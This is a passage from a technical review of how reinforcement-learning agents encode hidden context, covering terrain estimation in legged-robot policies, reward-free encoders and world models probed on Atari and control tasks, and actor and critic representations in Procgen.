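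A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $y$ be the true height and $\hat y$ the reconstruction, and suppose $\hat y$ is the best estimate that $h_t$ allows. The remaining error $y-\hat y$ is then unrelated to anything the later layers compute, so the best probe for $y$ is also the best probe for $\hat y$, and

$$R^2_{\text{true}}=R^2_{\text{reconstruction}}\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}.$$

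The published values fit this if the reconstruction accounts for 59% of the variation in the terrain, since $0.92\times0.59\approx0.54$. On this reading, $h_t$ holds a rough estimate of the terrain, and 92% of the variation in that estimate can still be decoded linearly just before the action. Pan and colleagues interpret the gap between the columns as a sign of closer alignment with the network's internal estimate than with the true terrain. The same gap would appear in any network that passes on an imperfect estimate.

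The reconstruction comes from the network under test, whereas the exact belief in a bandit task is calculated independently. Even if the reconstruction path had learned nothing and output an arbitrary weighted sum of $h_t$, a linear probe on $h_t$ would recover that sum perfectly. The evidence that the last layer contains terrain information is therefore the 0.54, since the 0.92 does not measure accuracy.

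Even that figure needs a baseline, because the policy's inputs include the body's tilt and joint angles, which already differ between stairs and flat ground. A probe on the current observation might therefore recover part of the terrain. The most useful comparison would be with the same network trained on reward alone. If its last layer scored well below 0.54, the difference would be due to the reconstruction loss.

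The reconstruction loss does not directly adjust the two policy layers, so they could have discarded the terrain estimate. But they are wide enough to pass on information the policy does not need, so finding the estimate there does not prove that the policy uses it. An intervention could settle this by editing the activations to encode a higher step and checking whether the robot lifts its foot further.

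### Did the reconstruction improve walking?

The ablations test the effect on behaviour more directly. Pan and colleagues retrained the same recurrent policy without terrain reconstruction, without reconstruction of the robot's state, and without either. Removing both caused the largest and most lasting drop in reward, progress to harder terrain, and accuracy in following the commanded speed. Removing only one had a smaller effect, perhaps because leg positions carry information about the ground. The version without either is an ordinary recurrent policy trained on reward, so the comparison is a fair test of adding known values to the training of an otherwise identical network.

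SWAQ was also compared with other designs on a simulated humanoid. The training program moved robots to harder terrain as they improved, and the table shows the highest average terrain level each design reached. DWAQ estimates the body's velocity and a learned terrain vector from recent observations and passes both to its policy.

| Policy | Observations it receives | Peak terrain level |
|---|---|---|
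| Blind, reward only | Current | 4.15 |
| Blind transformer, reward only | Last 16 | 4.49 |
| DWAQ | Current, plus a history of 10 | 4.82 |
| SWAQ | Current, plus recurrent memory | 5.54 |
| Recurrent policy with a height map | Current and terrain, plus recurrent memory | 5.89 |

SWAQ's peak is 15% higher than DWAQ's, which closes about two thirds of the gap between DWAQ and the policy that receives a map of the ground. SWAQ also needs 44% less computation per step. Pan and colleagues suggest that SWAQ does better because its policy does not have to learn how to use a separate estimate.

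The difference in memory may also explain the gap. At 50 steps a second, DWAQ's history covers 0.2 seconds, while SWAQ took about a second of contact with a staircase to roughly estimate its slope. A recurrent memory might have closed some of the gap for DWAQ. DWAQ had the smaller error in forward speed, 0.49 compared with 0.57, possibly because it estimates velocity explicitly or because it walked on easier terrain.

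Pan and colleagues also support the design with a theorem. Under certain assumptions, the performance gap between the best policy that uses the memory and the best one that uses the privileged values is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Like the CARL theorem about visible context, this theorem is about which policies exist, not whether training finds them.

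### Explicit and implicit estimates

Robotics researchers call an estimate explicit if it predicts physical quantities, such as a mass in kilograms, and implicit if it predicts a learned encoding of them. Pan and colleagues object that a predefined estimate can discard information the policy needs. Suppose a robot's sensor readings make flat ground and a 20 cm step equally likely. An estimator trained on squared error will output 10 cm, and a policy that relies on this number cannot distinguish this case from a definite 10 cm step. A memory that the policy can use directly could preserve the uncertainty, and so could an explicit estimator that outputs a spread along with the mean, as Lee and colleagues' decoder does.

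Engineers can check explicit estimates, for example by putting a known weight on the robot and comparing it with the estimate. They cannot do this with RMA's eight numbers. Pan and colleagues concede that separate estimates may remain valuable where engineers need calibrated outputs or independent verification. Engineers could keep SWAQ's reconstruction as a monitor, but the policy does not receive it, so a correct reconstruction would not guarantee that the policy was acting on the same information.

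An explicit estimate can be checked against the true state only if training on reward cannot change what the estimate means. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025), an estimator reconstructs the robot's situation and passes the reconstruction to the policy. When the policy's training signal could also alter the estimator, performance dropped and the reconstruction drifted from the true state. SWAQ trains its memory on both the reconstruction and policy signals but reports no such problem, possibly because its policy never reads the reconstruction, so training on reward does not push the reconstruction to represent anything else.

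Results conflict on which kind works better. In *SLR*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit estimates of ten privileged values, including friction and foot contact, with a vector learned without privileged values. The learned vector did best, and adding either kind of privileged estimate to it made the policy worse. They suspect that hand-chosen values describe varied terrain poorly.

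*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for changes to the robot's own body. Its explicit module estimates the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk. After a sudden change, the estimates reached the true values within 0.4 seconds, the length of the history the module receives. In simulation, the robot walked much better with this module than with a policy that maps its history directly to actions. That policy had no supervised estimates to learn from, so the labels may explain part of the gain. Joint ranges may also be easier to infer than RMA's motor strengths, because a leg that cannot bend past a certain angle reveals its limit quickly.

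Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *LOAD*, tested the two kinds separately and together. A four-legged robot had to cross a narrow beam with an unknown load on one side. One recurrent network, trained on reward, gave the policy six numbers with no fixed meaning. Another, trained on the simulator's values, estimated how the load had changed the mass, balance and inertia of the robot's torso. Reward could not alter this second network. With 8 kg on a beam 8 cm wide, the success rates in simulation were:

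| Load information given to the policy | Without the implicit numbers | With the implicit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| Estimated | 62.0% | 95.3% |
| True values | 78.6% | – |

The policy with only the implicit numbers did better than the one that received the true load, so the implicit numbers must encode something other than the load. A likely candidate is the body's forward and sideways velocity, which the policy does not observe directly but could infer from its history. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of how the load is represented.

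Adding the explicit estimate to the implicit numbers gained only 3.6 points here, a small difference for 192 trials per policy. The explicit estimate mattered more after Ren and colleagues trained students that used a depth camera instead of a perfect map of the beam. With an 8 kg load on a 10 cm beam, the combined student succeeded about 90% of the time, the implicit one 70% and the explicit one 12%. On the real robot, the combined policy carried one-sided loads of up to 6 kg across a 10 cm beam, while the implicit policy crossed only without a load.

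Other recent robots use both explicit and implicit representations. Nam and colleagues built a two-legged robot on large wheels that explicitly estimates its speed, its height and how much its wheels slip. It represents the pattern of contacts around each wheel implicitly, because the pattern is complicated and no sensor on the robot measures it. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) still trains explicit estimates of velocity, height and foot contact on simulator values. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) still trains a student to infer a teacher's privileged vector.

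A policy that receives the correct parameter may still be unable to act on it. Ren and colleagues trained with loads of up to 8 kg. With 10 to 12 kg, the mass estimates became less accurate, but the policy that received the true load and no implicit numbers also did worse. A better estimator could not have fixed that, because the policy had never learned to walk with so much weight.

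## Encoders and world models trained without reward

The walking robots' networks learned from reward, from the simulator's values or from both. A network can also learn from observations alone, by predicting or recognising what comes next, and engineers can then train a policy on top of it. This separates the encoder's training from the policy's most completely, because training the encoder requires neither a task nor labels.

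Echchahed and Castro distinguish decoupled encoders from reward-free ones. An encoder is decoupled if the policy's training signal does not alter it, and reward-free if rewards do not influence it at all. RMA's adaptation module was decoupled but not reward-free, because it learned to estimate a vector that reward had already shaped.

Most reward-free encoders learn from images, where the first difficulty is finding the objects on the screen. Researchers have therefore mostly probed them for state variables, such as the position of a ball, and rarely for context features.

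### Learning which observations belong together

A contrastive encoder learns to recognise which observations belong together. A typical training step goes like this:

1. Draw $N$ pairs of consecutive frames $(x_i,y_i)$ from recorded play.
2. Encode every frame as a vector $\phi$.
3. Score each first frame against every second frame in the batch, using $f(x,y)=\phi(x)^{\top}W\phi(y)$.
4. Adjust $\phi$ and the matrix $W$ so that each frame's true successor gets the highest score.

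The loss is the average of

$$\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,f(x_i,y_j)-f(x_i,y_i)}.$$

If the encoder gave every frame the same vector, all the scores would be equal and the loss would be high. To lower the loss, the encoder has to capture something that consecutive frames share and other frames lack, such as the player's position.

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) trained such an encoder, called ST-DIM, in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, and built a benchmark to test what it had captured. An Atari 2600 game keeps its state in 128 bytes of memory. The researchers used commented source code to work out which bytes held the player's position, the score, the enemies and so on, which gave them 308 labelled variables in 22 games. They then froze each encoder and trained linear probes to predict the variables. The table shows the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy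 from 0 to 1, on data from random play.

| Encoder | All variables | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Trained to compress and redraw the frame | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| CPC, an earlier contrastive method | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Trained on the true labels | 0.82 | 0.66 |

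An untrained network scores 0.44, so only 0.24 of ST-DIM's 0.68 is evidence of learning. The encoder trained to reconstruct the frame scored slightly lower than the untrained one. Anand and colleagues explain that a ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. ST-DIM compares small patches of the screen as well as whole frames, so its training favors representing every part of the picture.

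An encoder trained contrastively can learn to tell frames apart by one feature and neglect the others. In the game Boxing, that feature can be the on-screen clock. Picking the right frame out of 64 takes six bits of information, and a clock that reads differently in each frame can supply all six. CPC's encoder scored 0.79 on the clock but between 0.04 and 0.19 on the positions of the two boxers. ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 on the positions. The pixel predictor scored only 0.27 on the clock but did about as well as ST-DIM on the positions.

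The same reasoning applies to context features. Suppose the length of a pendulum is visible on the screen. If the other frames in the batch come from other episodes, encoding the length helps to rule them out, which lowers the loss. If they all come from the same episode, every candidate shows the same length, so encoding it does not lower the loss. Whether a contrastive encoder learns the context can therefore depend on which episodes the frames in a batch come from. Hidden context, such as gravity, is harder still to learn, because a single frame does not reveal it and the encoder would need a sequence of frames.

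In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained agents on their encoders, which Anand and colleagues had not done. Their contrastive method, ATC, matches frames a short time apart after randomly altering the images. The encoder learned only from this task, while reward trained the rest of the agent. In tests on Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, these agents did as well as or better than agents trained entirely on reward in most environments.

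That is good evidence that an agent can act well using a visual encoder trained without reward, but weaker evidence that keeping reward out helps, because the comparison both adds the matching task and removes the reward signal. Training an encoder on both would separate their effects. In another experiment, Stooke and colleagues pretrained encoders on expert demonstrations and froze them, and agents using ATC's encoder did best. Expert demonstrations contain no rewards, but they mostly show situations that matter to a good player, so the choice of data can still give the encoder some information about the task.

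### Can a ten-minute probe replace training an agent?

Training an agent on every candidate encoder is slow, and the results vary a lot between runs. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) asked in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* whether a probe could rank the encoders instead. They point out that earlier studies had probed for object positions and scores without showing that the probe results were related to how well an agent would play.

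One study trained encoders on 1.5 million frames of recorded Atari play, without the rewards, and froze them. One linear probe predicted whether a frame brought a reward, and another predicted what a fully trained agent would do next. The study then trained agents on the frozen encoders for 100,000 steps in each of nine games. A reward probe took ten minutes, compared with 8 to 12 hours for one agent.

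The reward probe ranked the encoders well. The rank correlation between its scores and the agents' average game scores, calculated from the published scores of nine encoders, is 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the action probe. Zhang and colleagues report a lower value for the action probe, 0.39. The reward probe was better at separating good encoders from bad ones than at choosing between similar ones. For example, an encoder with a probe score of 67.7 produced an agent that scored 0.83, while one with a probe score of 69.0 produced an agent that scored only 0.58, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

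The reward probe's success is unsurprising because its target is part of what the agent has to learn. An agent of this kind predicts a sum of future rewards, and the reward in the current frame is its first term. A probe for state variables has no such connection to the task. In Boxing, for example, averaging the results for seven variables gives the clock as much weight as the opponent's position. However, the reward probe needs some data with rewards, and it cannot rank encoders if rewarding frames look so distinctive that even an untrained network can tell them from other frames.

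### What world models encode

A contrastive encoder need not be able to predict anything by itself. A world model adds a second network that predicts how the encoding will change when the agent acts:

$$z_t=h(x_{\le t},a_{<t}),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\hat f(z_t,a_t).$$

The encoder $h$ turns past observations and actions into a vector $z_t$, and the dynamics model $\hat f$ predicts the next vector. Training adjusts both networks to bring that prediction closer to the encoding computed once the next observation arrives. This objective alone would allow a useless solution in which every observation gets the same vector and every prediction is perfect. Developers prevent this by also training the model to reconstruct the observation, predict the reward or keep its encodings spread out. An agent can use the trained model to try out sequences of actions before it acts, or train its policy on experience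 the model generates.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, who is not the Zhang of the 2022 study, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols, and a transformer predicts the symbols of the next frame. DIAMOND starts from random noise and gradually turns it into the next frame. The true positions came from the labels that Anand and colleagues had published. For Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, the best layers gave these $R^2$ values:

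| Quantity | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A linear probe can recover the paddle and the score from the raw pixels, so the perfect results for those two mean little, and the ball is the informative case. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes reached about 0.97 for the ball in both models.

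Even for the ball, the probes reveal more about image compression than about prediction. In IRIS, probing the part that compresses the frame already gave 0.83, and the ten-layer transformer raised this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles motion instead. Probing for the ball's velocity would test this, because a single frame does not contain velocity.

The untrained network, used as a control, gave a puzzling result. Its $R^2$ was −1.14 even for the paddle, whose position is obvious in the pixels, whereas the untrained network of Anand and colleagues kept a good deal of information about the screen. A score that far below zero means the probe overfitted its training data, so it does not show that the information was missing.

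Zhang also moved the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probe's direction, $h'=h+\alpha\hat w$, and measured how much the predicted symbols changed. The change grew with the size of the edit, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but the experiment does not establish this because the paper reports no edits in random directions for comparison. The experiment also did not measure whether the predictions changed in the right way. A stronger test would shift the encoded ball to the right and check whether the ball appears further right in the next predicted frame.

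Editing along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as editing along the ball's at the same strength. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle, but the paddle is also larger on the screen, so moving it would alter more of the picture.

### High reward from inaccurate predictions

Zhang did not examine how well an agent could play with either model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared three world models on decoding, prediction and reward in three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict reward. TD-MPC2 predicts reward but does not reconstruct observations. LeWM does neither, so it is the only one of the three trained without reward, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions.

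Each model was trained twice, once on images and once on the true state. Nonlinear probes then decoded positions and velocities from the frozen models. Errors are given as percentages of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values, so 100% means the encoding didn't help. Position errors were between 0 and 7% in most conditions. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22%, and the models trained on images did much worse than those trained on the true state.

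To test the predictions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave each model the start of an episode and the recorded actions, then let it run on its own predictions for $H$ steps. Their measure, latent rollout consistency, compares the result with the encoding of what really happened:

$$\text{LRC}(H)=R^2(z_H,\hat z_H).$$

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images even though their predictions soon became inaccurate. The same was true of a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on the true states of 30 tasks, for which the rank correlation between reward and 30-step accuracy across tasks was −0.11. On most of the walking tasks, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero. The conclusion also held when each model's own controller generated the test data, which avo
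ids the unfamiliar situations that random data might have created.

TD-MPC2 can succeed like this because it plans only three steps ahead and then relies on a learned estimate of future reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed that estimate, the policy and the reward predictor, and planned with the frozen dynamics alone. With a long enough planning horizon, the version trained on true states still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on the pendulum and the cart. The version trained on images reached only about 550 and 400, because the parts trained on reward had been making up for a poor model of the world.

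Since velocity was the weak point, the next experiment supplied it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the image models on the cart and pole with the true velocities as an extra input to the encoder. These are the results for LeWM:

| Input to LeWM | Velocity error | Accuracy after 10 steps (LRC) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 130% | 79% | 171 |
| One image and true velocities | 1.3% | 99% | 195 |
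| Three images | 10.2% | 97% | 151 |
| Three images and true velocities | 1.3% | 100% | 178 |
| True state | 0.7% | 100% | 757 |

With one image, adding velocities cut the decoding error by a factor of 100 but barely changed the reward. TD-MPC2 already did well, and adding velocities reduced its velocity error from 11.5% to 1.9% and made its predictions far more accurate, again with little change in reward. DreamerV3's predictions and reward both got worse. Good velocity decoding was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high reward.

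LeWM's low rewards may be due more to the length of the task than to the encoding. Swinging up the pole takes much longer than the 30 steps over which the researchers measured accuracy, so small errors have time to grow. LeWM earned a reward of 757 when it received the true state, so planning was not the obstacle.

### Encoders for parameters that stay fixed

All the quantities in those experiments change from step to step. Training a world model to predict the next state should also lead it to learn context features, because it cannot predict a pendulum's motion accurately without some information about gravity and the pendulum's length. A recurrent world model may store that information in its memory, but mixed with recent positions and velocities.

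Reale and Russell (2022), in *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters*, found a simple way to separate the two without labels. The model predicts each next state twice, once with its current memory $h_t$ and once with the memory from a randomly chosen other moment of the same episode, $h_{p(t)}$. Training minimises the sum of both errors:

$$\sum_t \big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t,h_t)\big\rVert_1+\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t,h_{p(t)})\big\rVert_1 .$$

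Remembering gravity is equally useful for predictions at step 5 and step 50, but the car's position at step 5 does not help predict step 50. Training therefore favors storing only what stays the same, and storing it early. The current state reaches the prediction by a separate path, so the memory does not need to carry it.

The second stage compares memories by their effects. Reale and Russell take a fixed set of $P$ states and actions and define the distance between two memories as the average difference between the predictions they lead to:

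$$d(h_i,h_j)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big\lVert\hat f(s_p,a_p,h_i)-\hat f(s_p,a_p,h_j)\big\rVert_1 .$$

They then train another network to map memories to points separated by these distances. In a perfect model, the distance between two pendulums that move identically, such as those with $(g,l,m)=(10,1,1)$ and $(20,2,0.25)$, would be zero. But the distance does not depend on reward, so two contexts can be far apart even if the same policy is best in both.

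Reale and Russell tested the method on a car climbing a hill under three strengths of gravity, a robot arm with three levels of joint torque, and a drone with an unknown payload or air temperature. They trained on 5,000 unlabelled episodes per environment, then used 30 labelled episodes to predict the hidden parameter in 100 others. Each prediction came from the labelled episodes with the most similar encodings. The new encodings gave more accurate estimates than an ordinary world model's memory in all four cases, and reached their best accuracy sooner. The distance-based stage added little for the car but a lot for the arm and the drone.

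The ordinary memory may have contained the same information in a form that is harder to read. Comparing episodes by the similarity of their memories works badly when most of the variation in those memories comes from positions and velocities. A linear probe trained on more labelled episodes could learn to ignore that variation. The results therefore show that the new encodings are easier to read, which is useful when labels are scarce.

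Reale and Russell also compared a world model with memory to one without, to find which observations carry evidence about a hidden parameter. When the drone's payload was hidden, memory improved predictions of vertical velocity by a factor of 5.3 but did not improve predictions of the battery level. When the temperature was hidden, memory improved predictions of the battery level by a factor of 8.3. An agent that could not observe its battery would have much less evidence about the temperature. Reale and Russell did not train a policy on any of these encodings.

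Other reward-free methods miss context features by design. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, look for the parts of an environment that an agent can control separately. Their method compares what happens after an action $a$ with what happens after doing nothing, $a_0$. If the action affects only one factor $s_j$, all the others cancel:

$$\log\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{T(s'\mid s,a_0)}=\log\frac{T(s'_j\mid s,a)}{T(s'_j\mid s,a_0)}.$$

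In the paper's example, a desk lamp has one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing the result of pressing one switch with the result of pressing neither isolates a single property. The method separated the controllable factors in images of three grid-based tasks better than earlier methods. In DoorKey, the hardest task, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The $R^2$ between each factor and its best match in the encoding averaged 0.57 on this task.

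DoorKey places its door at random at the start of each episode and keeps it there, so the door's position is a context feature. No action can move the door, so its position cancels out of the ratio, and the encoder did not isolate its vertical coordinate. A rival method that does not depend on control partly isolated it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues accept their encoder's result because, they argue, the agent needs to perceive the door but does not need a separate factor for it. Gravity and any other parameter that the agent cannot change would cancel in the same way.

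*Dreaming of Many Worlds* builds context into the world model and tests it on CARL environments. It concludes that contextual world models help agents handle new contexts without further training. This supports the idea that the world model plays a role in generalisation, but it does not show whether a model can discover the context on its own. If a model receives gravity as an input, finding gravity in its activations with a probe is not evidence that the model inferred it.

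### How far probe scores predict control

A state probe tests only the encoding, not the predictions made from it or the actions based on those predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider separated these stages in their experiment with a planner that used the true simulator, by adding noise to one part at a time. Adding noise to the dynamics lowered the reward, but the encoding was still perfect and the probes still scored an $R^2$ of 1. Adding noise to the encoder while keeping the dynamics exact made the long-range predictions collapse, but decoding remained good and the reward could stay high.

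Actions can also depend on how an encoding arranges information, which a probe for individual variables does not measure. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation World Model*, train an encoder so that a straight line between two encodings describes a route the agent can follow. For two moments $t$ and $u$ of a recorded episode, the point on the line for an intermediate moment $m$ is

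$$\tilde z_m=(1-\alpha)z_t+\alpha z_u,\qquad \alpha=\frac{m-t}{u-t}.$$

A second network learns to recover the recorded actions from neighbouring points on the line. Training uses no rewards. To reach a goal, the agent encodes the current image and the goal image, draws the line between the two encodings, and uses the second network to predict the actions along it.

Probes recovered the state about as well from this encoder as from LeWM's on three tasks, but less well on the fourth, in which an agent moves between two rooms. The new method still succeeded 99.7% of the time on that task, compared with a published 87% for LeWM. The encoder alone may not explain the difference, because the two figures come from separate studies and LeWM searches for its actions, while the new method reads them off a line.

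The method's own variants make a cleaner comparison. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, removing the straight-line loss cut the success rate from 96% to 39%. Another loss, applied to the encodings of real frames, raised the state probe's $R^2$ from 0.95 to 0.98, but every variant that kept the straight-line loss succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. Making the block's position more decodable did not improve the success rate once the encoding contained enough information about it.

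Probe scores did track control performance in some experiments. The reward probe's ranking of Atari encoders was one example. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found another with LeWM when they scrambled the true state of the cart and pole before the encoder received it. With mild scrambling, the position error was about 0.5% and the planner solved the task. With more scrambling, the error exceeded 1.5% and the planner failed. In both studies, the researchers varied the encoding and kept the general method of control the same. The relation did not hold across different kinds of agent, because a learned policy or value estimate can compensate for a poor encoding, and a weak planner can fail even with a good one.

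A probe is therefore most useful for comparing encoders that will feed the same kind of controller, and its target should be something the task depends on. Context features have no equivalent of the Atari ranking. The closest is Ndir and colleagues' comparison of two encoders per environment. In MountainCar, the encoder that revealed more about the engine's power produced the policy that generalised worse. A proper test would train a range of reward-free encoders under varied gravity, probe each for gravity, and compare the probe scores with the returns on new gravities of agents that differ only in their encoder.

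## Actors and critics: which of them should encode the environment's identity

An encoding's usefulness depends on how the rest of the agent uses it. In many agents, the actor uses an encoding to choose actions, and the critic uses the same encoding to predict how much reward will follow. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues tested whether the two benefit from the same information about the environment in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used Procgen video games, where the known context is the identity of the level.

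### A label that describes nothing

Procgen generates each level from a whole number called a seed. Agents usually train on 200 levels and then play new ones, so researchers know exactly which training level an agent is in. But the seed's value doesn't indicate what the level is like, so levels 17 and 18 may have little in common, whereas gravities of 10 and 11 m/s² are similar.

An agent that has learned how the right torque depends on gravity may be able to handle a gravity it wasn't trained on, but recognising level 17 doesn't help an agent on a new level. Researchers also can't run the usual test of a probe on new contexts, because a probe trained to name 200 levels has no correct answer for the 201st. They can only measure how well the activations distinguish the training levels.

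This measurement cannot distinguish memorised identities from useful knowledge. If an agent trains on 100 pendulums that each have a different gravity, a precise encoding of gravity also identifies each pendulum. A finding that actors do better without level identity therefore does not imply that they should discard gravity.

### Why a critic benefits from recognising levels

In algorithms such as A2C and PPO, the critic predicts the return, and training compares this prediction with the outcome of each action. The difference is an estimate of the action's advantage, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. After training, the agent can run without its critic.

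An actor and critic can share layers until close to the output, or each can have its own network. When they share layers, the critic's errors in predicting reward also change the features that the actor uses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting reward but poor for improving the policy.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the conflict with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that always lies to its right. The two levels start the same way apart from their colours, and the best first action in both is to move right. But a trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, their starting positions are worth 9.76 and 9.51 points.

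The screen does not show how long the level is, so the critic can predict the difference in return between shorter and longer levels only by recognising the level, for example by its black or blue background. If the actor shares the features the critic uses for this, its choices may also depend on the background, and it may then act badly in new levels.

Raileanu and Fergus found that shared networks trained on more levels predicted value less accurately but did better on new levels. This is weak evidence, since the number of levels could cause both. Their comparison of designs is more convincing. Their agent DAAC has separate actor and critic networks, and the actor's network also learns to predict the advantage. On new levels, it scored 162% of what PPO scored with a shared network. A version that predicted the advantage but still let value errors train the shared network generalised worse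 than DAAC in the four games they compared. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts DAAC for the same reason.

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found that PPO did much worse on Procgen when the actor and critic had separate networks. Raileanu and Fergus explain that the actor's training signal is sparse and noisy, so the actor relies on value prediction to learn useful visual features. Cobbe and colleagues' algorithm, PPG, therefore uses separate networks but periodically trains the actor's network to predict value as well, while discouraging changes to its actions.

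Garcin and colleagues got better results from PPO with separate actor and critic networks than with a shared network, on both training levels and new ones. Part of the gain may come from a better training schedule. The shared network made three passes over each batch of experience, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine, and Cobbe and colleagues had already found that critics tolerate much more data reuse than actors. Network size does not explain the gain, since the separate networks beat a shared one with four times as many parameters.

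### What the separated networks encoded

Let $Z$ be a network's representation of the current screen and $Z'$ its representation of the next one. Garcin and colleagues estimated four kinds of mutual information at the end of training. The table shows how each changed in PPO when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
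|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | identifying the training level $L$ | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | predicting the reward still to come, $V$ | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | identifying the action $A$ taken between two screens | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | telling consecutive screens from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The last row shows the largest difference. Relative to a value of 1 for the shared network, the actor's value is 0.04 and the critic's is 4.24, about 100 times the actor's. The actor's current representation gives almost no information about its next one, while the critic's gives a great deal.

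The directions of these changes are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The estimator uses the distances between nearby samples, and Garcin and colleagues gave it 4,096 time steps, or about 20 per level. Its estimate was sometimes higher for a representation than for the screen that produced it, although a representation can't contain more information than its input. They attribute this to the estimator underestimating the information in high-dimensional observations such as images. Other settings of the estimator gave broadly the same results.

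The action measure also treats actions with the same effect as different. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, points out that Procgen offers 15 actions, but only 4 to 11 of them have different effects, depending on the game. If two buttons are equivalent, it is impossible to tell from a pair of screens which one the agent pressed, just as it is impossible to tell from a pendulum's motion which of two equivalent sets of parameters produced it. A fairer measure would treat equivalent actions as one.

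### An actor that needs only two states

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an invented task in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent sees the parts on the line, which one is up for inspection, and the specification they must meet, which differs between levels. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

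Suppose these rewards are 1 and 0, and a level has three parts, of which the second is defective. This is all that each network would need to represent under the best policy, without discounting:

| Part | Actor's representation | Critic's representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | accept | 3 points to come |
| 2 (defective) | reject | 2 points to come |
| 3 (good) | accept | 1 point to come |

The actor must compare the part with the specification, but once it has found the right action, it can discard everything else, including the part's shape and the level's identity. If every part is equally likely to be defective, the actor's current state gives no information about its next one. The critic's states follow each other in a fixed order, so $I(Z;Z')$ is high. These states also give some information about the level, because only long levels have high values.

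The critic's representation encodes how many parts are left but not whether the current one is good. Garcin and colleagues conclude that an actor given only this representation should reject every part to avoid ending the episode early, but whether that is the best policy depends on the defect rate. If 10% of parts are defective, rejecting all three earns 0.3 points on average and accepting all three earns 2.4. An actor that can distinguish good parts from defective ones can earn 3.

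The trained PPO actors only partly reached this ideal. They retained 52% of the level information in the screens, compared with 65% for the shared network and 88% for the critic. Some of what the actors retained may be unavoidable. If one level has more defective parts than another, even the two-state actor rejects parts more often there, so its state is a clue to the level.

### How recognising levels can harm an agent

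An actor may learn to recognise levels because doing so earns more reward in training. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) proves that a policy that generalises can be suboptimal on a limited set of training levels. The paper compares relying on memorised levels to speed-running, where a player knows a game so well that they can jump without checking for hazards where they will land. It tests this in CoinRun, where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin at the end of the level.

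| Agent | Score on the 500 training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 500 levels | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| Trained on 500 levels as an ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Trained on unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The agent with unlimited training levels did worse than the first agent on the 500 levels but much better on new ones. When it succeeded on the 500 levels, it took about five more steps, though this varied widely between levels. The ensemble averaged the choices of several policies, each specialised in some of the levels, so a shortcut that worked in only a few levels had little influence.

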